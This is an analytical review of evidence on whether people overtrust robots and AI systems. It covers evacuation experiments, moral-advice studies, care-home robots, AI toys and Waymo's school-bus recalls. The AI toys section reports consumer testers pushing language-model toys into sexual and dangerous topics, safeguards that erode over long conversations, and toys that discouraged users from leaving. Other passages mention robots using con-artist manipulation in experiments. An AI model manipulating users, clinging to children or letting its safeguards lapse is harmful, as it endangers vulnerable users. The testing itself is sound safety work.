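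People in the main experiment may have had good reason to follow the robot. The way back was full of smoke, and the robot pointed somewhere else. Its earlier mistake had wasted time but put nobody in danger. The experiment also had no group without a robot, so it can't show how many people would have tried the back exit anyway. The dark room is much clearer evidence of overtrust because people could see that the instruction was bad, but only two of the six obeyed it.

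### Other evacuations

Alan Wagner, one of the researchers on the Georgia Tech experiment, later ran a larger one at Pennsylvania State University. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning participants, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The experiment had 112 participants, and the paper reports that 95.28 percent followed the robot. That percentage fits 101 of 106 people, so the calculation probably left some participants out. The result confirms that people readily follow a robot guide in a building, but it doesn't show overtrust, because the robot had given them no reason to doubt it.

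People behaved very differently in an online simulation by the same group. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, had a simulated robot lead each participant to a meeting room by way of a pointless figure of eight around some office cubicles. When the emergency began, the robot pointed one way and a crowd of animated people ran the other. Both exits were equally far away. Without any message from the robot, 78 percent of participants followed the crowd and 12 percent followed the robot. Other participants saw a message, with about 60 people for each version:

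| Message from the robot | Followed the robot |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| A request to follow it "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| A request to follow it because it was an emergency robot | 32% |
| A request to follow it because it knew the closest exit | 44% |

Only the last two messages did reliably better than no message. The most persuasive one gave a false reason, since neither exit was closer. A language-model robot can produce a plausible reason for any instruction, so this result is more worrying than the 12 percent is reassuring. But the participants were at home and risked only their time.

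The difference between 12 and 95 percent probably has several causes, including the crowd, the robot's earlier mistake and the lack of real smoke. The crowd may matter most. Robinette's participants were alone with the robot, but if the nurses in a care home run left while the robot points right, a visitor has good evidence that the robot is wrong.

In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) could name only one test of a physical evacuation robot on people outside his own research. In that test, by Boukas and colleagues, the robot shortened the evacuation but got only about 12 percent of evacuees to follow it. Kohiyama and Kaneko (2014), in *Effective Indoor Evacuation Guidance Using a Robot*, had also tested robot guidance on people in Japan and found that it helped. Neither result suggests that people follow evacuation robots too much.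 If a robot helps people get out, the roughly 88 percent who don't follow it may be in more danger. Wagner warns that researchers can't assume laboratory results predict behavior in a real emergency.

### Compliance without trust

In a study by Maha Salem and colleagues (2015), a robot asked participants to do odd things, such as pour orange juice over a plant. It had been behaving erratically with some of them. According to *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021), participants did most of what the robot asked, even when this damaged property or leaked information. The erratic behaviour made them rate the robot as less reliable and trustworthy, but it didn't make them less willing to comply.

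The participants in this study obeyed the robot even though they had noticed that it was faulty, so they made the decision without the overconfidence that critics say causes it. A warning about the fault would have given them no new information. They may have obeyed because refusing felt awkward, because the harm was small, or because they assumed that the researchers wanted them to.

Serena Booth and colleagues (2017) ran a field experiment in which a remotely controlled robot outside a locked student dormitory asked passers-by to let it in. Groups did so about 70 percent of the time. People on their own let it in only 3 times out of 16, but when it carried food, as if making a delivery, more than three-quarters of them did. Fifteen participants suspected that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and thirteen of those let it in anyway.

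Most of those thirteen can't have been very sure of their suspicion. Still, it's odd to say someone trusted a robot too much when she thought it might be a bomb. People hold doors open out of habitual politeness, and a group may do it more readily because each person assumes somebody else would object if anything were wrong. Restricting where a robot can go would prevent this harm more reliably than giving people better information about what it can do.

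Aroyo and colleagues mention other experiments in which a robot used con artists' techniques to obtain sensitive personal information from participants and persuade them to conform to its suggestions and gamble money. Berzuk and colleagues caution that researchers often stage such demonstrations to exaggerate the effect, using behaviour that robots couldn't manage on their own in the real world. This caution is less reassuring now that language models allow a robot to keep up a persuasive conversation without a hidden human operator.

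Children may be more easily influenced by robots than adults are. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues used a classic test of peer pressure, in which a person says which of several lines matches another after hearing everyone else give the same wrong answer. Adults gave in to a group of people but not to three small humanoid robots, while children aged seven to nine did give in to the robots. The children's accuracy fell from 87 percent alone to 75 percent with the robots, and about three-quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots' answers. The children could see the lines, so they didn't depend on the robots for information. Most of their answers were still right, and the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to a single robot they knew well.

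Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018) surveyed parents about robots in children's health care, such as powered frames that help a child walk. A child might rely on the frame beyond its limits, for example on stairs it can't manage, and a parent who badly wants it to work may be too emotionally involved to judge the risk. Children could plausibly be injured this way, which is a good reason to run experiments, but a survey of parents doesn't measure how much children rely on such a device.

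### Trust that falls after errors

People do not always overlook a robot's mistakes, so overtrust is not universal. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015), in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people online to find their way out of a simulated maze twice under time pressure, with the option of a robot guide each time. When the robot guided them badly, 53 percent reported less trust in it. People who said they trusted the robot also tended to choose to use it, with a correlation of 0.745 (1 would be a perfect match). In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) report that a single mistake had caused a large loss of trust in their earlier experiments.

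This group therefore found that after a robot made errors, people distrusted it in the on-screen maze study but obeyed it in a smoky corridor. One difference is that people in the maze study chose in advance, calmly and privately, whether to have a guide, while those in the corridor had to act at once with the robot pointing in front of them. The care home manager planning the night shift is more like the people in the maze study, and she may well take the robot's mistakes into account if she knows about them. A resident who meets the robot during a fire alarm is more like the people in the corridor.

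Trust can also recover while a robot is still making mistakes. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), younger adults watched a robot arm perform a bathing task, successfully at first and then with deliberate errors. Their trust fell when the errors began, then returned to its earlier level although the errors continued. They may have become complacent or learned that the errors were harmless. They couldn't change what the robot did, so the study measured their attitudes rather than their reliance on it.

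Similarly, 62 percent of participants in *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024) said that errors had lowered their opinion of a robot's reliability, but 84 percent still considered robots reliable and 93 percent were willing to work with them again.

In a 2011 meta-analysis of studies of trust in robots, Peter Hancock and colleagues found that the robot's own characteristics, above all its performance, contributed most to trust, and that features of the surroundings had only a moderate effect. This shows that trust tends to rise and fall with performance, but not that people trust robots the right amount. They could trust a good robot more than a bad one and still trust both too much.

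People sometimes overreact to a machine's mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and seen its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The model wasn't a robot, but a nurse could make the same mistake by switching off a useful fall detector after two false alarms.

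Whether someone relies on a robot too much also depends on what it would cost to check. *The Development of Overtrust* reports a study in which participants imagined going on holiday while a robot fed their cat. They could phone to check that the cat had eaten, but then they would miss an outing. After a number of successful feedings the robot failed, and the study counted those who had decided not to check as overtrusting it. But a decision can be reasonable and still turn out badly. Checking is worthwhile if:

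probability of failure × harm from failure > cost of checking

If a person knows only that the robot has succeeded n times in a row, a standard estimate of the chance that it fails next time is 1/(n + 2), which is one in ten after eight successes. That may be low enough to skip checking on a plant but not on a cat. In a care home, a failure does much more harm and a check usually takes only a short walk, so relying on the robot can be a mistake even when it rarely fails.

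### Trust in the robot or trust in the experimenter

Robinette and colleagues didn't claim to know why people followed their robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several of their suggestions. Participants may have realised they weren't in real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. If any of these explanations is right, the experiment doesn't show that people overestimate robots.

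When the researchers asked participants why they had followed the robot, most said either that it knew more than they did or that nobody would or could have programmed it to lead people astray. The second reason depends partly on trust in the people responsible for the robot. A student in a university building can assume that whoever put an emergency robot there tested it, just as she assumes that someone has inspected the lifts.

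It matters which explanation is right, because the remedies differ. If people trust the robot's abilities, telling them what it can't do could help. If they trust the institution, they would probably also follow a wrong arrow on the wall, and making the robot less humanlike wouldn't help. But the institution's endorsement would also be present outside the experiment. Helen has good reason to think that her care home wouldn't use a robot that gives dangerous directions. If the manager has overestimated the robot, Helen's reasonable trust in the manager could put her at risk.

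*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality experiment designed to avoid implying that participants must follow the robot. The robot takes them around a university building, tells them that they can go anywhere and use any exit, and gives them time to explore. In a second building, after the robot has made two obvious navigation errors, a gunman attacks. For one group, the robot then announces that it will power down, which shows what people do without its advice. The Georgia Tech experiment had no such group. For the other participants, the robot recommends hiding instead of using nearby exits, and finally tries to lead them towards the gunman.

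In virtual reality, it is harder to rule out that people follow a robot because they don't believe they are in danger, since they know that a simulated gunman can't kill them. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* compared matched fire alarms in physical and virtual buildings, and found that people chose exits and trusted the robot to a similar degree in both. This is evidence that virtual experiments can replace physical ones, but one would also expect this result if participants in the physical building didn't believe in the fire either.

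Participants' willingness to do what the study seemed to require can't explain all the results. Those in the online simulation mostly ignored the robot, and four of the six people whom a robot directed to a dark room didn't go there. Booth's passers-by hadn't agreed to take part in a study. There is good evidence that people often do what a robot tells them, but much weaker evidence that they do so because they overestimate it.

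### Advice from a robot that guesses

An experiment can measure overtrust more directly if the robot's advice is worthless and only the experimenter knows it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used this design in a simulation of drone warfare. In each trial, participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each picture showed whether the place contained enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, which described itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile.

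The 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their answer 58 percent of the time when the robot disagreed. They were right in 72 percent of trials before hearing from it, and in 54 percent after it disagreed. They still used some judgement, since reversing that often regardless of whether they had been right would have lowered their accuracy to about 46 percent.

How often a sensible person would reverse depends on what she believes about the robot. Let a be her own accuracy and r the robot's. There are only two possible answers, so if they disagree, one of them is right, and the chance that it is she is:

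a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r]

With a = 0.72 and a robot that guesses (r = 0.5), this chance is 0.72, so she should never give way. It falls to one half only if the robot is as accurate as she is. A participant who was trying to be right and still gave way must have thought the robot at least as accurate as herself on that trial. Participants averaged only 55 on a confidence scale from 0 to 100, and those who gave way had been less confident than those who didn't, so she may also have underestimated herself.

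Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people believed in its competence and weren't merely obeying an authority. That is plausible, but participants rated the robot at the end, when those who had followed it had a motive to think well of it. Participants reversed their decisions as often when the robot was on a screen as when it was in the room. In a second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike of several virtual robots only modestly more than the least humanlike one.

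This is some of the best evidence that people overestimate a robot's accuracy and act on that overestimate. Although the stakes were moral, the judgement was about what a picture had shown, not whether it was right to kill. The experiment is therefore more relevant to a nurse who accepts the robot's report that Helen is asleep than to one who accepts its view that Helen's secret doesn't matter.

### Moral advice

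Moral questions usually have no agreed right answer against which to measure overtrust. Researchers can partly get around this by giving different people opposite advice. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl (2023) used arguments that ChatGPT had given at different times for and against sacrificing one person to save five. They showed each of 767 Americans one of these arguments, then asked for their own view of such a dilemma. People tended to agree with whichever argument they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About 80 percent said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but the judgements people said they would have made without it also leaned towards the advice.

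The two pieces of advice can't both have been right, so at least some people shifted toward the wrong view. But they may have been responding more to a good argument than to the chatbot's supposed expertise, as people can when they read a pamphlet.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), a much longer field study, compared a robot with a human adviser. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked with an assistant, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then faced a war dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. About six million people in total would die if all the civilians were saved, and about four million if all the soldiers were saved. The assistant recommended, in writing, the option with the fewest deaths.

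After the advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with the robot and 10 of the 21 with the human changed their answers. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original answer.

The robot and the human seem equally influential, but with groups this small the true difference could be about 25 percentage points either way. A greater problem is the lack of a comparison group that got no advice. Some people change their answer just because they are asked again, and we can't tell how many of the 30 did so. Those who did respond to the advice may have had good reason to, since each recommendation drew attention to something that matters. The results show that a trusted robot's advice may influence people about as much as a person's, but they don't show that the cadets trusted the robot too much.

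People's stated views of robot advisers suggest more caution than this. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, recruited 555 people to read a story in which a repairman asks an assistant whether to divert a runaway train. Readers gave a robot assistant less moral trust than a human one (3.7 against 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 7), but overall they trusted the capability of both about equally. The gap in moral trust may be wider in the general public, because the analysis excluded the 39 percent of readers in the robot groups who rejected the idea of blaming a robot.

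People may thus treat a robot's directions to an exit differently from its moral advice. If so, the evacuation experiments are a poor guide to how much they will defer to a robot about Helen's privacy. But the cadets were swayed as readily by the robot as by the human, and Aroyo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people obeyed morally controversial requests from a very humanlike robot, even though the requests broke rules set beforehand. Krügel's chatbot had no body, and the cadets' robot gave its moral advice in writing, so neither study tested what happens when a language-model robot argues a moral case aloud to someone who knows the robot well.

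### Norms that a robot seems ready to break

A robot can influence moral judgement without giving any advice. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) describes robots that ask a question whenever an instruction is ambiguous, before they check whether the instruction is acceptable. If someone tells such a robot to punch the student, and there are two students, it asks whether the person means Alice or Bob. If the person says "Alice", the robot refuses because punching her is forbidden. But people normally ask for details only if the answer affects what they will do, so the question implies that the robot would have been willing to punch somebody.

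In a series of experiments, people who observed an exchange of this kind became more convinced that the robot would consider the act permissible, and they also came to see it as more permissible themselves. Jackson and Williams then built a robot that first simulates each interpretation of an instruction and asks only about the acceptable ones. Their tests indicate that this reduced both effects, which makes it more likely that the robot's question, and not just hearing someone propose violence, had weakened the norm.

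The same thing could happen in the care home even if no one overestimates the robot. Suppose the manager tells it to delete the record of a refused tablet, and it asks whether she means Helen's record or that of Helen's neighbour. A new nurse who overhears this may conclude that deleting such records is normal there, even if the robot then refuses. The experiments measured what people thought permissible, so they don't show whether the nurse would be more willing to delete a record herself.

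## Records of robots in homes, care, schools and streets

Most experiments on reliance last minutes, and the researchers choose when the robot fails. In care homes, nurseries and city traffic, failures are unplanned and sometimes happen after months of use. Records from these settings seldom include a control group, and often nobody counted how many times people used the robot without trouble.

A harmful failure supports the claim that overconfidence in robots is dangerous only if somebody expected the robot to do better and acted on that expectation. If the robot drops a tray on Helen's foot because a bolt has come loose, that is an ordinary fault, and knowing the robot's abilities would not have helped her. But if the manager had it carry boiling soup because she believed it never dropped anything, her overconfidence contributed to the harm. Records usually describe the failure in detail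 but contain little about what people expected, so we often can't tell whether overconfidence contributed.

### The Paro seal in care homes

Paro moves its head, flippers and tail, coos when someone strokes it, and can learn to respond to a name. It was the most studied device in the literature that *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* reviews.

In an early New Zealand trial, Robinson and colleagues (2013) gave 17 older people an hour with Paro on two afternoons a week for 12 weeks. Another 17 had crafts, films or bingo. According to *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, the Paro group had slightly less depression and loneliness, but there was no main effect on quality of life. People also touched and talked to the robot more than they did a resident dog.

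Larger samples have since made the evidence clearer, but the measured benefits are still modest. *Development of Mind–Body Interventions for the Emergency Department* reports that a 2023 meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials, with 1,461 participants, found a moderate reduction in medication use and small reductions in anxiety, agitation and depression among older adults with dementia.

It is harder to say how much of these effects comes from the robot. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* examined sixteen systematic reviews and describes the comparison throughout as usual care. A resident who gets Paro, a robotic seal, also gets a visit, a break in the routine and someone who brings the seal and talks about it. If she is compared with a resident who gets none of these, the robot is credited with their effects as well.

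*Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* describes a study of 30 residents with dementia, some of whom spent time with the robot seal Paro and others with a toy lion. Residents talked more to Paro than to the lion, and the Paro group showed more positive expressions and reported less loneliness. But both groups interacted more with staff, so the lion, which is much cheaper, seems to have produced part of the social benefit.

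That study ran for an unusually long 18 months, but the sessions lasted 15 minutes and took place every three to six months. A robot seen so rarely may stay a novelty indefinitely, so the study can't show whether a resident would still talk to Paro after meeting it every day for a year. The people recording the smiles may also hope to see them, and *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People* lists observer bias among the weaknesses of such research.

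These trials show a modest benefit, and overestimation is hardly an issue in them because nobody gave Paro anything to decide. The robot seal can soothe Helen without understanding anything. However, the outcomes in these summaries are mostly moods, symptoms and medicines. Sharkey and Sharkey worried that relatives would visit less, and testing that would require counting visits.

### Whether robots save staff work

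Sellers of care robots often promise that the machines will help residents and reduce the staff's workload. If a manager plans her rota around a reduced workload and the robots don't save staff time, residents could receive less care.

The best recent evidence for relief comes from *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, which tested Paro without a health professional to run the sessions. The researchers randomly assigned six facilities to one or three sessions a week for a month, and the analysis included 85 participants. In the group with three sessions, the caregiver burden score fell by 3.29 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26). Residents' symptom severity fell by an estimated 1.98 points, with an interval from a fall of 4.10 to a rise of 0.15.

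The trial's report attributes the second, non-significant result to a lack of statistical power. That may be right, but two extra sessions a week might also do very little for symptoms. The burden score comes from a questionnaire about how much residents' symptoms distress their carers, so a carer could find Helen's evenings less upsetting and still work just as many hours.

In ordinary use, people also have to run the sessions with the robot seal Paro, which takes some of their time. A Canadian team that has studied Paro in four care homes since 2016 reports, in *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*, that sessions lasted 5 to 30 minutes and had support from families, students, and recreational, rehabilitative and nursing staff. The homes wanted enjoyable activities for residents, so needing this support was not a failure.

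More direct evidence of added work comes from the anthropologist James Wright, who did fieldwork in a Japanese care home that was trying out three robots and concluded that they tended to create work for the staff. Staff soon stopped using a lifting machine because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Pepper could lead an exercise class, but a care worker had to stand next to it and copy its movements so that residents would join in.

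Japan's government had promoted care robots as a response to the shortage of carers, but the robots in this home needed carers to operate them, and the harm was lost time. The planners overestimated the robots, seemingly because they overlooked the fetching, charging and supervising that a demonstration leaves out. Faces and warm voices had nothing to do with the mistake. This is only one home, and a better lifting machine might save work elsewhere.

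### Toddlers and a small humanoid

Fumihide Tanaka, Aaron Cicourel and Javier Movellan (2007) put QRIO, a knee-high humanoid made by Sony, among toddlers aged 18 to 24 months at a day-care centre in California for 45 sessions over five months. The quality of the children's interaction with the robot improved over the first 27 sessions. For the next 15, the researchers made QRIO behave predictably, and the quality dropped quickly. Quality recovered in the last three sessions, when they restored the robot's full range of behaviour. By the end, the children treated QRIO more like another child than a toy.

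The drop in interest in the middle suggests that the children were responding to how QRIO behaved, because interest should have faded from the start if novelty alone had held their attention. Still, the study covered only one classroom and couldn't show what growing up with such a robot does to a child. The adults also gave QRIO no responsibility, so whatever the toddlers believed about it put nobody at risk.

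### Toys that run on language models

The talking toys now on sale are simpler machines than QRIO, and most can't walk, but they can converse about almost anything. Families use them at home, often with no researcher or teacher nearby. By October 2025 China had more than 1,500 registered AI toy companies, according to an Ars Technica article that SoylentNews reposted, and the maker of the Miko robot claims to have sold over 700,000 units.

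Consumer groups have tested these toys by talking to them as a child might, sometimes a persistent one. The American consumer organisation Public Interest Research Group (PIRG) included them in its annual toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). In the passages that FlowingData (2025) quotes, PIRG found that some makers had added safeguards, but that these varied in effectiveness and could fail completely. One toy discussed sexual topics at length and brought up new ones itself. Two toys sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving.

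*‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, tested three toys and judged 27 percent of their responses unsuitable for children, including material on self-harm, drugs and unsafe role play. A child at play wouldn't hear unsuitable replies at that rate, because the testers were deliberately looking for problems. These reports give no figure for normal use from any maker or consumer group. The 27 percent therefore shows that the safeguards fail when users push against them, but not how often children do so.

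How the safeguards fail matters more for overestimation than the percentage. In PIRG's 2026 tests of seven toys, two marketed to children as young as three at first responded as if the user were a child, but stopped doing so in longer conversations. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that the Alilo Smart AI Bunny began to degrade after about 20 minutes and the GoLabs AI Panda after 30 to 40. A careful parent who tests the toy for ten minutes will see the safeguards working and reasonably but wrongly expect them to keep working.

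The panda could also resume a conversation a month later, and switching it off and on didn't restore its safeguards once they had weakened. A teenager could therefore weaken the toy's safeguards by talking to it, and a four-year-old could play with it in that state the next day. Neither the child nor the parent would see any sign of the change.

Repeating a question can produce a different answer. When a producer for an Atlanta television station asked the Alilo toy where the matches were in the house, it offered stories and learning instead. When a reporter asked a similar question on another occasion, it suggested a kitchen drawer near the stove, then asked whether he would like to learn more about how matches work, according to WSB-TV's *‘Would you like to learn how matches work?’*. Libert and colleagues found similar instability in leading models.

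In a study published in March 2026, Cambridge researchers watched children and their parents play with Gabbo, a soft toy made by the American company Curio. Ars Technica describes the study as the first of its kind on a commercially available AI toy. Gabbo didn't talk about drugs, but it was bad at taking turns in conversation, and the resulting misunderstandings kept interrupting the children's play. One girl told Gabbo that she loved it, and a boy called it his friend. The problems visible in ordinary play were therefore the misunderstandings and the children's affection for the toy. The scandalous conversations came from adults who deliberately sought them, so they are a good reason to fix the toys but a poor guide to how children's play with them usually goes.

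Makers and retailers have responded, unevenly:

- One toymaker suspended sales of all its products for a safety audit after PIRG's 2025 report, as The Daily Signal's *‘Trouble in Toyland’ Sounds Alarm on AI Toys* (2025) relates.
- Miko changed its robot. When PIRG tested it again in 2026, it no longer clung to a user who wanted to leave, and parents could switch off the chatbot while keeping the stories and games.
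- OpenAI said it had banned the toymaker FoloToy from its models, but PIRG later found FoloToy still on the market, according to The Defender's *‘Not for Kids’*.
- Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed online listings for toys that PIRG had flagged in 2026. Amazon then announced that it would require approval before sale, Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons* reports, and New York and California have legislated.

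It isn't always clear whose model a toy uses. The Alilo's box lists an OpenAI model, but *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI told Ars Technica it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no traffic from Alilo's domain. Parents who trust the toy because of OpenAI's name may be relying on a company that doesn't know about the toy.

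A filter that stops working after 20 minutes is an ordinary fault. It becomes a case of overestimation if a parent leaves a child alone with the toy because the packaging advertised "kid-friendly AI", as Miko's did. That surely happens, but nobody has measured how often. Common Sense Media's survey of 1,004 parents found that 49 percent had bought such a toy or were considering it, but parents can buy one without believing the packaging. R.J. Cross, who ran PIRG's tests, told CBS News in *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids* that many developers lack the technical knowledge to make an adult chatbot safe for children. If she is right, those developers overestimated their own products, which makes them a clearer example than the parents.

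### Humanoids with a person behind them

In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with deliveries planned for 2026. The company said NEO would do some chores by itself. For chores it hadn't learned, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset could guide it remotely at times the owner had agreed to.

When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before the launch, a person operated it throughout. It still took over a minute to fetch water from a nearby fridge and about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X did show her a video of the robot performing simple actions by itself.

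A remote operator makes it hard for the owner to learn what the robot can do. If the operator performs a share q of the chores, then:

success rate the owner sees = q × operator's rate + (1 − q) × robot's own rate

Suppose the operator does 80 percent of the chores and succeeds at 95 percent of them, while the robot does the rest alone and succeeds at 40 percent. The owner sees a success rate of 84 percent. If she credits all of it to the robot, she overestimates its unaided success rate by 44 percentage points.

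This needn't hurt anyone while the operator is there. The buyer is paying for a service that works 84 percent of the time. The trouble would start when she relies on the robot while no operator is connected, say by asking it to keep an eye on her father overnight. 1X was open about the arrangement, so a buyer who reads the terms knows that people are involved, but she can't tell from the clean dishes how much of the work they did.

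Stern saw a demonstration of an early machine, and later versions may do far more alone. Stern documented no harm, so we can't use the visit to judge whether home humanoids support the danger claim. It would help to know what share of chores operators perform in ordinary homes each month, but makers have not published that figure, so households can only guess.

### Driverless taxis at stopped school buses

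Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In all 50 states, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The taxis aren't social robots, but they have to follow this rule, which protects children. A camera can show whether a car stopped and waited, so there is much less to dispute than in a test of politeness.

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the extended stop arm. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the file that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened in response, says similar incidents had very likely happened before, given how far the cars had driven. Waymo told ConsumerAffairs, for *How do self-driving cars behave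 around school buses?*, that the lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car's angle.

Waymo's engineers then found a more general cause, which the company described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature that kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

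The car had two good rules, staying out of a bus's way and waiting for the children, but it had them in the wrong order for this situation. Groff and Symons argued that machines can't rank competing principles, and this car failed to do so correctly on a question any learner driver can answer. Waymo then changed the software so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over standing still for the bus. A programmer could write that ranking down once somebody had noticed the case.

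The software fault was ordinary, but Waymo's response to it was closer to overestimation. The company finished installing a fix on November 17. Three days later the Austin school district, which had counted 19 violations by then, asked Waymo to stop running during the hours when children get on and off buses. Waymo refused, according to the district (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, CBS News, 2025). *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient. By late January the district had documented 23 violations, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) confirms that they had continued after the fix.

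Waymo expected its cars to stop for school buses and kept them on the road on that basis, but they broke the rule again. The case doesn't fully support the claim that overconfidence is dangerous, because Waymo might have kept the cars on the road even with an accurate forecast. It says they are safer around school buses than human drivers are. Its chief safety officer also pointed out in Lung and Carlson (2026), *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, that none of the incidents had involved a collision.

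In one of the later violations, on the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed it, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal transport investigators. The software had correctly requested help, so any overconfidence in this case was in the remote worker's reliability.

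### How often the taxis fail

Unlike the toys, the taxis come with a rough denominator. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in the autumn of 2025. The company linked 12 police citations to the defect, all between September 25 and November 14, which is about seven weeks:

12 citations / 14 million miles ≈ 1 citation per 1.2 million miles

Failures should be counted per school bus encounter rather than per mile, since most miles are driven with no school bus nearby. Waymo says that its cars handle thousands of these encounters every week. If that meant 2,000 a week in the autumn, the cars received 12 citations in 14,000 encounters, or about one in 1,200. The true failure rate could be well above this, because many violations never lead to a citation and an "encounter" may include buses that weren't loading children. Comparing the cars with human drivers would require the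 rate at which ordinary drivers pass the same buses. Waymo's safety board looked at such rates before it decided on the recall, but the recall filing doesn't include them.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after November 17, 2025. That majority does not by itself show that the fix failed, because NHTSA gives no count and the two periods are very different in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and roughly nine months of school followed before the inquiry opened. If the reports cover that whole time and the fix had changed nothing, about four-fifths of the incidents would have come after it, even with no growth in the fleet. A bare majority would therefore mean that the cars had improved considerably. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according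 to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

The case with an injured child is harder to classify. On January 23, 2026, a girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her. According to the company's own peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour.

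That comparison concerns braking, and "the same situation" presumably includes arriving at 17 miles an hour. A local parent who saw the double-parked car, the other children and the crossing guard might already have been driving very slowly. For a driver, social competence means reading a street in this way. Other parents would have been going faster. NHTSA is investigating how the car is meant to behave around schools at those hours, so it may learn whether the software took the setting into account. Until then, nobody can say whether the collision resulted from a lack of competence or from bad luck that a good driver would also have had.

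### Police officers and closed lanes

Waymo filed two more recalls in November 2026, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Both concerned situations where people had temporarily overridden normal traffic rules.

The first recall followed cases in which cars drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, none with a collision or injury. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan reports that in one incident a Waymo car tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which police cars slow all the traffic behind them. California's regulator banned the cars from freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving across the country while it worked on a fix.

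The second recall stems from a crash on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. According to the filing, as described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped when an officer signalled, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from its cameras. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

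Human drivers know without thinking that an order to stop still holds when the person who gave it is out of sight. The car had recognised the gesture and obeyed it, so it would have passed a test that checked only whether it stops for a raised hand, but it lacked this unstated part of the norm. The models in NormAct often failed in a similar way.

The officer may have overestimated the car. After stopping it, he or she could reasonably have turned to the other lanes, as with a human driver, but the published accounts don't include what the officer expected. If bystanders do treat driverless cars this way, giving passengers better information won't help, because the mistake is made by people outside the car.

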